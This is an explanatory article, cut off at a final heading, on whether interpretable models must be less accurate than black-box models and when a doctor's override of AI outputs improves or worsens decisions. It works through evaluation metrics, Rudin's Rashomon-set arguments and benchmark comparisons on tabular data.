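# Trade-offs between explainability and accuracy in AI systems, and when human intervention lowers performance

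## What do explainability, accuracy and human review mean, and how are they connected?

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which people can understand how a system arrives at its output. It matters most when the output affects someone's health, liberty or money. In those cases, people usually also demand that the system be accurate and that a human check its output. Much of the debate rests on the assumptions that a model people can understand must be less accurate and that human review improves the output. Both assumptions can be tested against evidence, but the terms need to be defined first.

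Suppose a hospital wants to predict which surgical patients will suffer a serious complication, so that nurses can watch them more closely. It could use a simple score that adds up points for age, poor kidney function and an emergency operation, with the total giving the risk. Or it could use a neural network, a model with millions of numerical settings that a computer has adjusted to fit past records. The network predicts somewhat better. The hospital must choose between them and decide whether a doctor has to confirm each output before anyone acts on it. Heart surgeons face a similar choice in practice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of the field, compares machine-learning models with the risk scores that surgeons already use.

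### Measuring a model's performance

Suppose the hospital tests the network on 1,000 past patients, 100 of whom had a complication. The network estimates each patient's risk, and the hospital flags everyone above a chosen threshold.

| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here (70 + 810) / 1,000, or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a complication whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without a complication whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

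Accuracy is the most natural of these measures and the one most likely to mislead. A rule that flags nobody is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, so it is 90% accurate, two points better than the network, even though it misses every complication. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the event becomes rarer.

Accuracy also treats a missed complication and a false alarm as equally bad, which doctors almost never believe. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour operated on. Among 894 women, ADNEX at that threshold caught 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and also flagged 164 of the 460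 benign ones, for an accuracy of 79%. When the researchers corrected the model's risk estimates, which had been too low, sensitivity rose but specificity and accuracy fell.

Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, so researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a complication than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The hospital's data contain 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with a complication and one without. If the model's only output were "flagged" or "not flagged", it would rank 70 × 810 = 56,700 pairs correctly and 30 × 90 = 2,700 wrongly, and tie on the remaining 30,600. Ties count as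 half, so the AUC would be (56,700 + 15,300) / 90,000, or 0.80. The full risk estimates can also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups, which usually raises the AUC.

The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so dividing every risk estimate by a hundred would not change it, but would change the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 go on to have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham had the slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk and would have led to overtreatment. At the usual threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. A claim that one model is "more accurate" than another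 therefore means little unless the measure is known. Calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of medical machine learning, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The points score is an interpretable model: a doctor can read its workings directly and redo the sum by hand. The neural network is a black-box model, too large and tangled for anyone to follow. (Some vendors also keep simple formulas secret, and people call those black boxes too.)

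The hospital might hope to avoid the choice by buying the network and adding a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterward. One common method runs the black-box model on data from many patients and fits a small, readable model to the outputs. Another marks the parts of an image, or the entries in a patient's file, that most influenced the output.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black-box models. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the hospital could use the explanation instead, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and the doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

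A simple model can also match another model's predictions while using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race affected its predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so the fitted model can put weight on race even if COMPAS does not use it as an input. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not. She prefers to call such fitted models summaries of predictions.

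Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way. A surgeon who gives reasons for operating is not describing how her brain reached the decision, but her colleagues learn something from those reasons.

Whether a model is interpretable depends on who is reading it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. A model that a statistician can understand in an afternoon may not be interpretable to a surgeon with thirty seconds. Interpretability also depends on more than the type of model. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short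 formula can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

No agreed measure of interpretability exists. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally test an explanation on real users doing their real work. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a given case. In the least demanding test, the researcher counts rules or tree branches, without involving users, and treats a low count as readable. Large comparisons of models depend on counting because user studies on hundreds of datasets are impractical. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used such proxies in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, on the ground that no objective measure works across different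 types of model. Counts cannot show whether a list of five rules is easier to read than a sum of ten terms. Rudin cites the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but a researcher who sets the limit at seven will exclude a twelve-rule list that a patient reader could manage. The choice of limit affects how much less accurate interpretable models appear to be.

### Human alone, AI alone, assisted human

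*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. This broad definition includes an engineer who watches for a slow decline in a model's performance over months. The hospital's question is about a narrower case, in which a doctor sees each output and may override it by replacing it with a different decision.

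To judge whether that helps, we need to compare three arrangements: the human alone, where the doctor decides without the AI; the AI alone, where the hospital uses the output as it stands; and the assisted human, where the doctor sees the output and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success. Augmentation means the assisted human does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which the paper calls synergy, means the assisted human does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

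A made-up example shows how these two standards differ. Over 1,000 cases, the doctor alone is right in 70%, the AI alone in 85%, and the doctor assisted by the AI in 78%. A study that compares only doctors with and without the AI would correctly report a gain of eight percentage points, but it would not show that using the AI alone would have gained fifteen. The assisted doctor makes 70 more errors than the AI alone.

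To see where those errors come from, suppose the doctor and the AI would disagree on 310 of the 1,000 cases, and that wherever they agree, the shared answer stands. The AI is right in 230 of the disagreements and the doctor in 80. The doctor keeps her own answer in 170 of them, and is right in 50 and wrong in 120. In the other 140 she switches to the AI's answer, and is right in 110 and wrong in 30. She gets 160 of the 310 right, twice as many as she would have alone, but 70 fewer than the AI.

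Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general rule behind this arithmetic. If an answer that the human and the AI agree on always stands, complementarity holds if and only if the human is right more often than wrong both when overriding the AI and when giving way to it. The invented doctor meets the condition for giving way (right 110 times, wrong 30) but not the one for overriding (right 50 times, wrong 120).

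Real experiments have found both outcomes. In one that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time by itself. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which is complementarity.

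Many studies measure only augmentation, and sometimes that is enough. Where law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to a machine, a hospital needs to know only whether its doctors do better with AI than without it. Complementarity also has limits as a standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that a poor doctor and a poor model can achieve it by being less bad together than either is alone. It does not account for the size of the gain or the time spent achieving it. It can be confirmed only after the correct answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do for a current patient.

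### From explanation to better results

One argument for connecting explainability to human review is that an explanation helps a person judge whether an output is right and correct any errors, which improves decisions. Lawmakers have used this reasoning. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists criteria for software that advises clinicians. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

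Each link in the chain can be tested by experiment. To find out whether explanations help people judge outputs, a researcher can show doctors a mixture of right and wrong outputs, give explanations to only some of the doctors, and compare how often each group tells right from wrong. A doctor may understand how a points score works and still not know whether a particular patient will have a complication. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI highlights a path through a maze, anyone can quickly trace it to check that it works. Predictions of re-arrest don't allow this kind of check, and nor do most medical tasks. A readable model also lets people see what it leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge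 who could read the model would know to allow for that.

Testing whether people correct errors requires counting overrides and checking each against the truth, because a raw count combines overrides that fix errors with those that introduce them. Good judgment may not be enough. For Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the overseer can spot the mistake and has an effective way to intervene. Testing whether decisions improve requires running all three arrangements on comparable cases. Asking doctors whether they found the explanation helpful does not test any of the links. Fok and Weld cite studies in which explanations made people more confident in their decisions, but caution that this confidence does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

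## Why can a simpler model be less accurate, and why is it often not?

The belief that a readable model must be less accurate is older than deep learning. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known early version of it in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced their data and drew conclusions from the fitted formula. He sided with the other 2%, who treated the mechanism as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. One lesson he drew was "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy", which he called the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation.

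In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin (2025) replies to Breiman and quotes his bluntest statement of the trade-off: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He and three colleagues had published CART, the standard method for growing such trees, in 1984. He later invented the random forest, which combines many trees and predicts better than one tree but is unreadable.

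A chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, helped spread the idea that explainability and accuracy trade off against each other. It appeared in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the agency's call for proposals for a program on explainable AI. The chart plots learning performance against explainability, with deep learning as the best performer and the hardest to explain, and decision trees at the opposite end. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the agency's own account, describes it as a "notional graph" of what seems to be an inherent tension. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had units. She also doubted that a tree-growing method from 1984 could be fairly compared with a deep network from 2018. The chart shows what people believed about the trade-off but doesn't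 establish whether they were right.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) used standard statistical theory to study this question in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort every model under consideration into interpretable or not interpretable without looking at the training data. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from a subset of the models. With or without this requirement, the computer picks the available model that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

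The chosen model's error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error that the best model in the set would still make with unlimited data. It includes errors that nobody could avoid, because two patients with identical records may fare differently. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from choosing on limited data and so missing the best model. If *R*(*h*) is the share of new cases that a model *h* gets wrong, *ĥ* is the chosen model and *h*\* is the best one in the set, then

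*R*(*ĥ*) = *R*(*h*\*) + [*R*(*ĥ*) − *R*(*h*\*)]

where the first term is the approximation error and the bracket is the estimation error.

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can never reduce the approximation error. The full set of models includes every interpretable one, so its best model is at least as good as the best interpretable model.

Estimation error, by contrast, can fall when the set of models is smaller. A model may fit the training data well because it is good or by luck, and a larger set is more likely to contain a lucky one. Suppose every model's training error is within 3 percentage points of its true error. The best model's training error is then at most 3 points above its true error. The chosen model's training error is no higher than that, and its true error is at most another 3 points higher, so it is at most 6 points worse than the best model. In general,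 the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error in the set. Removing models can shrink that largest gap but cannot widen it.

The possible gap between a model's accuracy on its training cases and on new cases depends on the number of training cases and the flexibility of the set of models it is chosen from. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of cases that the set can fit perfectly, whatever answers are attached to them. If the VC dimension is 100, there are 100 patients for whom some model in the set would match any pattern of complications, even a random one, so the hospital would learn nothing from a perfect fit to those patients. The standard upper bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training cases, so a hundred times as many cases make the bound ten times smaller.

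Invented figures can illustrate how this affects the hospital's choice between a points score and a neural network. Suppose the estimation errors shrink at the rate in the bound.

| | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 20% | 15% |
| Estimation error with 500 cases | 2% | 10% |
| Total error with 500 cases | 22% | 25% |
| Estimation error with 50,000 cases | 0.2% | 1% |
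| Total error with 50,000 cases | 20.2% | 16% |

The points score is 3 points better than the network with 500 cases, but 4.2 points worse with 50,000. The two perform equally well at about 1,280 cases. A small hospital and a national health service could therefore run the same comparison and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

As the data grow, the difference approaches the gap between the two approximation errors, which is 5 percentage points here. If the best possible points score had an approximation error of 15.5%, the network's lead could never exceed half a percentage point, however many patients the hospital recorded. So even with a large dataset, choosing an interpretable model loses much accuracy only if no interpretable model comes close to the best black-box model.

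The hospital also can't work out the crossing point by counting the network's millions of settings, because the bound covers the worst case over all possible data. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a set of models with an enormous VC dimension may behave like a much smaller set on the data at hand.

### What additive models miss

Whether a readable model can come close depends on how the inputs combine to produce the outcome. Many of the strongest readable models are generalized additive models, which score each input by a curve and add up the scores:

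*g*(*ŷ*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *ŷ* is the prediction, *β*₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is the curve for one input, such as age or blood pressure. The function *g* puts the prediction on a scale where adding makes sense, usually the logarithm of the odds for a yes-or-no outcome. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line, and this restriction can matter a great deal. For example, Rudin observes that the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off, a pattern that a straight line cannot follow.

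A doctor can read such a model one curve at a time, because the contribution of age is the same whatever else is true of the patient. But the model can make errors when the effect of one input depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose that two signs are each present in half of all patients, independently of each other, and that a patient has the disease when exactly one is present. The four combinations are equally common. A score that gives one point per sign and flags every patient with at least one point gets three of them right.

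| First sign | Second sign | Disease | Points | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0 | No (right) |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 1 | Yes (right) |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 1 | Yes (right) |
| Present | Present | No | 2 | Yes (wrong) |

The best additive rule is right for 75% of patients, and more data will not help. Under any additive score, the two combinations with disease have the same total as the two without, because each pair includes each sign once as present and once as absent. A threshold could separate sick from healthy perfectly only if the total for the sick were higher, so no choice of points can achieve this.

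A decision tree with two levels gets all of them right. It splits on the first sign and then, on each branch, on the second, and it is small enough for a doctor to memorize. So other interpretable models need not share the additive model's failure. Adding a term for the pair, *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), to the additive model also fixes the problem. Here, that term would subtract two points when both signs are present.

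Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared models on six datasets, including one with 17,379 records of bike rentals. On that dataset, a linear model had a root-mean-square error of about 142 rentals. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it penalizes large misses heavily. An additive model reduced the error to 100, and letting it also use pairs of inputs reduced it to 49. The two black-box models had errors of 41 and 56. Commuting would explain the pattern, because eight in the morning is busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, and a single curve for the hour cannot show both.

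On these data, requiring an interpretable model raises the error by about 100 rentals if "interpretable" means linear, 59 if it means additive, and 8 if it means additive with pairs. The last model is interpretable only in a generous sense, because the software's default setting allows five pair terms for every input. With 13 inputs, that means up to 65 surfaces to inspect besides the 13 curves. Koike complains that the fitted shapes are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. His own alternative allows only fifteen smooth bumps, each over one pair of inputs. Its error on the bike data was 66, so there is a trade-off between these two models, although both count as readable.

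### The cost of finding a good simple model

A good readable model may exist and still be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from the theory of computation, using rules that consist of three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and no vaccination) or (fever and stiff neck)". These rules are easy to read, but unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false, no method can reliably find one from data in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. Checking every rule is impractical even for small problems. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, each alternative can require each input to be present or absent, or ignore it, which allows about 3.5 billion alternatives and some 4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose three.

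A computer can avoid this difficulty if it is allowed to return a longer rule. The rule "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" is true exactly when eight shorter conditions all hold. Each condition takes one letter from each bracket, such as "A or C or E" or "A or C or F". Every rule with three alternatives can be rewritten this way. With 20 inputs, there are 40 possible letters (each input present or absent) and so 40³ = 64,000 possible conditions. The computer starts with the full list, goes through the patients who have the disease, and removes every condition that any of them fails. If some rule with three alternatives fits the data perfectly, the remaining conditions together will too.

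This method takes very little computing time, but the doctor who wanted a one-line rule gets a list that may run to thousands of conditions. It also needs more training cases, because there are far more possible lists than possible short rules, so some inaccurate list is more likely to fit the cases by chance. A hospital that insists on the short rule needs less data but more computing time.

So an interpretable model may perform poorly only because the search for a good one failed. CART grows a tree one question at a time, choosing each question by how much it helps immediately. In the example of the two signs, neither question helps without the other, so such a method has no basis for starting with either. Rudin criticizes Breiman for judging all decision trees by CART's performance, though she grants that he could hardly have done otherwise with the computers of 1984. Newer programs search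 for the best small tree as a whole. The theoretical result concerns the hardest cases, and on many practical problems these programs finish in seconds or minutes.

### Many good models

Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin used this observation to argue against him.

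Interpretable models predicted loan defaults about as accurately as black boxes on data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO released the data in 2018 for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organizers believed that no interpretable model could match the black boxes. Models had to predict from 23 facts about a person's credit history whether that person would default. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of seven kinds of model. A neural network with eight layers was right 72.2% of the time, boosted trees (a large collection of decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) 72.3%, and logistic regression 73.1%. An interpretable additive model scored highest, at 73.8%. A single decision tree with seven leaves, which a program found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%. Accuracy varied by about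 two points from one test sample to the next, so these differences mean little.

The models relied on the inputs to different degrees. When the researchers scrambled a risk estimate from an outside source, loss (a measure of error) rose by 18% for the boosted trees and 2% for logistic regression. When they scrambled the share of available credit that a person had used, loss rose by 23% for logistic regression and did not change for the additive model.

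Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) built a theory on this observation in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within a small margin of the best, such as one percentage point. They claim that if the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Models can be pictured as points on a map, with models that make similar predictions close together. The models with low error occupy a region called the Rashomon set, and simple models are scattered over the whole map. If every point in the region is within one unit of a simple model, then any circle with a radius of one unit centered in the region contains a simple model. A region wide enough to hold one such circle therefore contains at least one simple model with low error, and a region with room for four circles that do not overlap contains at least four. The larger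 the region, the more simple models it must contain, and this is known before anyone has found one.

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the simple models must be spread widely enough across the map that every good complex model has one nearby. Second, error must change gradually from place to place. Otherwise, a small step from a good model could lead to a bad one, and the low-error region would be too ragged to contain any circles.

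In a calculation from the same paper, 1% of 100,000 models are good, and 526 are drawn at random to represent the simple models. The probability that at least one of the 526 is good is above 99%. If 5% of the models are good, 104 draws are enough. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random. Real simple models could all be bad, as the additive models are in the example of the two signs, even when many complex models are good.

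They also concede that most of the conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets that people use, but they offer an indirect sign. When several unrelated methods predict about equally well, as they did on the loan data, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is likely to be worthwhile. This check is useful because running half a dozen standard methods takes far less work than finding the best small tree. However, only the search can confirm that a readable model of the required accuracy exists.

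Breiman claimed both that many different models predict equally well and that accurate models must be complex. Rudin argues that these claims do not generally hold together, because where there are many good models, some of them will be simple. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared extremes. His simple models were linear models and CART trees, while hers include any model that fits on an index card, such as an additive model or an optimized tree.

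Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac (now FICO) made much the same point in his commentary on Breiman at the time. He had found that models using 27 to 36 facts about a borrower did equally well on new cases, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. Neither Hoadley's scorecard nor the theory can settle how often such cases occur.

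Rudin also argued from her own work predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data from the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power company's engineers could read the simpler model. Their comments helped her team find faults in the data and restate the problem, which improved accuracy. This benefit does not show up when methods are compared on a fixed dataset, because nobody goes back to correct the data.

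In her earlier paper, Rudin called it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. She was writing mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of past arrests. The theory of approximation and estimation error supports her claim that the trade-off is not inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that the trade-off never occurs.

### What noise does

If the argument needs a large Rashomon set, we need to know when to expect one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) links large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows on the day of his release.

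Their explanation has four steps. First, noise makes a model's measured error less certain. If a model's true error rate is 5%, the rate measured in a sample of 500 cases will typically be off by about one percentage point; if the true rate is 30%, it will typically be off by about two. Second, this uncertainty makes it easier to choose a model that only looks good on the training data. Third, the analyst tests the model on cases kept aside, finds that it does worse, and switches to a simpler kind of model. Fourth, a larger share of the models in a simpler set come close to that set's best. For instance, making trees deeper adds bad trees much faster than good ones. With so many good models left, there is a fair chance that some are simpler still.

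The researchers tested parts of this by experiment. They randomly flipped some of the answers in real datasets and used cross-validation, which tests each model on cases withheld from training, to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen tree became shallower as they flipped more answers. Across 19 datasets, the share of near-best models fell as the trees grew deeper or the linear models used more inputs. In another test on 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the answers and counted every good tree of limited depth. The count rose on average with the noise. They say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these, without tight theoretical bounds.

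The fourth step is weaker than it looks because it compares simple models only with the best *simple* model, and all of them could be equally mediocre. The comparison with complex models comes from the third step, in which the analyst finds that the simpler kind does at least as well on new cases. That finding depends on the amount of data. The hospital with 500 patients would switch to the points score, but with 50,000 patients and the same noise, it might switch back.

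In the example of the two signs, noise narrows the accuracy gap between the tree and the best additive rule even with unlimited data, because it lowers the tree's accuracy more. Suppose that chance reverses the outcome for 20% of patients, whatever their signs. The tree is then right for 80% of patients. The additive rule is right for 80% of the patients in three combinations and 20% in the fourth, or 65% overall, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. If chance reverses the outcome for 40%, the figures are 60% and 55%, and the gap is 5 points. The gap shrinks in proportion to the noise but remains at any level below 50%, and at 20% a patient would still have good reason to prefer the tree.

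Rudin's 2025 paper accordingly sets two conditions. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones well enough. One of Koike's datasets fits. The task was to distinguish people with diabetes from people without it, using 21 health indicators for some 70,000 people. The area under the curve was 0.825 for a linear model, 0.829 for an additive model and 0.831 for an additive model with pairs, against 0.823 and 0.824 for the two black-box models. The dataset was large, so a shortage of data does not explain why the simple models did well. The linear model evidently captures almost all the information about diabetes in these indicators.

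Bike rentals are also unpredictable, since they depend on things like riders' whims, but the linear and additive models still did badly on them because they left out interactions between variables. Adding interactions between pairs of variables fixed this, and Rudin and colleagues recommend such models for data that need more complexity. Rudin's claim therefore holds for the bike data, but only if a model with dozens of interaction surfaces counts as interpretable.

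### Why images and language are different

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and language, and she does not extend her claim to these fields because, she argues, their problems are not noisy. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can in principle be right every time. Measured errors then reflect real differences between models, and there is no noise to lead the analyst to choose simpler ones.

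The theory of Dziugaite and colleagues suggests another reason why a simpler model can be less accurate. A simple set of models usually has a lower estimation error than a complex set, but it can lose this advantage when the complex set contains a nearly perfect model. The bound on the complex set's estimation error is then inversely proportional to the number of cases rather than to its square root. Suppose the simple set has a capacity of 100, the complex set has a capacity of 2,500, and there are a million labeled photographs. Leaving constants aside, the bound is √(100 / 1,000,000), or 1%, for the simple set and 2,500 / 1,000,000, or 0.25%, for the complex set. The simple set is at a further disadvantage if none of its models recognizes chairs well.

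Simple models can also do well when the data has little noise. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the right answer is almost never in doubt. Nearly every method does well on it because the digits are so distinct that many different boundaries separate them.

Her explanation fits language less well. She calls a problem noisy if the answer is still random when the input is known. Predicting the next word of a text, the task developers use to train large language models, is noisy because most sentences could continue in several ways. Simple models do badly at this task, though they should do well if noise mattered most. No short formula over separate words comes close to a model that takes account of grammar, context and facts about the world, so her second condition fails whether or not the first holds. It also fails for photographs, because a model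 that adds up points for individual pixels cannot find a chair that could be anywhere in the picture.

A task without noise can also arise with tabular data, when someone fits a simple model to a black-box model's outputs, as some post-hoc explanations do. Those outputs contain no randomness because a complicated function determines them exactly. Rudin and colleagues point out that there is generally a trade-off between simplicity and fit in this case. On the loan data, a short tree could match the neural network's accuracy in predicting defaults and still fail to reproduce many of the network's individual predictions. A bank could then use the tree to predict defaults with almost no loss of accuracy, but the tree would be a less faithful post-hoc explanation of the network than the bank wanted.

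## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

The accuracy loss from interpretability is the accuracy of the best black-box model on a task minus that of the best interpretable model. In theory this loss can be large, negligible or even negative, so its usual size has to be measured. Most measurements come from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient, columns for age, blood pressure and kidney function, and a last column for whether the patient had a complication.

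Hospitals, lenders and courts mostly use tabular data because many of their records, such as lab results, repayment histories and past convictions, already fit into columns. These columns mean something to the people who use them, so a loan officer can judge a rule about missed payments in a way that nobody could judge a rule about a single pixel of an X-ray.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites early work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Later studies looked more closely at how the loss varies between datasets.

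### Small models against black boxes

A 2022 benchmark compared interpretable and black-box models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The researchers limited interpretable models to seven elements, meaning leaves in a decision tree, rules in a rule list, or weighted inputs in a logistic regression. The black-box models were random forests, neural networks, and support vector machines with a curved boundary between the two outcomes. Trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements also counted as black boxes.

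The main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that have the event. F1 equals 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), so it is low if either is low. In the first example, the hospital's network flagged 160 patients and identified 70 of the 100 complications, so its precision is 44%, its sensitivity is 70% and its F1 is 0.54.

The best black-box model beat the best interpretable model on 68.89% of the datasets, or 62 of the 90. On most datasets the gap was small. On a few it was very large, and on a few others the interpretable model was far ahead. The gap tended to be wider where a straight line separated the two groups poorly, and narrower where the data were noisy, as the theory would suggest. (Oddly, the researchers' closing advice is to try black-box models when noise is high.)

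The figure of 62 may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose the best model in each group by its score on the test cases, which favors the group with more models because one of them is more likely to score well by chance. The black-box group had three types of model plus any oversized trees, rule lists and regressions, while the interpretable group had only three types.

### Surrogate models

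The same researchers tried to improve the small models by training them on the large models' predictions instead of the real outcomes. A simple model trained this way to copy a black-box model is called a surrogate model.

People mostly use surrogates as post-hoc explanations of a black-box model, but a surrogate can also replace that model and make the predictions. A doctor can then read the model that produced the output, and any mismatch between the surrogate and the black-box model matters only if it makes the predictions worse.

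The researchers suggest that copying predictions can work better than learning from real outcomes because the black-box model filters out noise. Suppose a frail 85-year-old happens to recover from emergency surgery without trouble. A small tree trained on real outcomes may use one of its seven leaves to fit his case, leaving fewer for more common patterns. A random forest trained on many similar patients would probably predict a complication for him, so a tree that copies the forest wouldn't have to fit the exception.

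Surrogates scored slightly higher on average than small models trained directly on the outcomes. The gain came from the datasets where a black-box model had been ahead, and the difference was not significant on the others. Some of the gain may be due to two extra methods that the researchers allowed for building surrogates but not for training models directly.

### Additive models

The 2022 benchmark left out two strong types of model, boosted trees among the black-box models and generalized additive models among the interpretable ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs to find the best settings, it concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

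This conclusion, like Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not necessary, is consistent with large accuracy losses on some datasets, such as the one on bike rentals. Twenty datasets are too few to show how common such losses are.

Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, but they compared interpretable models only with one another. Their study therefore shows how much the choice of interpretable model affects accuracy, but not how much accuracy interpretable models lose compared with other models.

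In tests on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number such as the length of a hospital stay, nine methods ranked in a stable order. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. Linear models came last. A few properties of a dataset, such as how closely a straight line fits it, were enough to predict which method would do better.

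For classification, where the outcome is a category, a comparison of seven methods on 79 datasets found no stable ranking. EBM had a slight edge, but apart from one weak method the scores overlapped heavily, and the properties of a dataset didn't help predict which method would do best. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no prediction only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, so two models with quite different curves can agree about nearly every patient. When a model predicts length of stay, every day of error counts against it.

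Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for the smallest adequate model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax." They gave each method one processor core and at most 100 minutes to find good settings for each split of a dataset, so the slowest methods might have done a little better with more time. A few extra hours of computing matter little to a hospital that trains a model once a year.

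### Tabular foundation models

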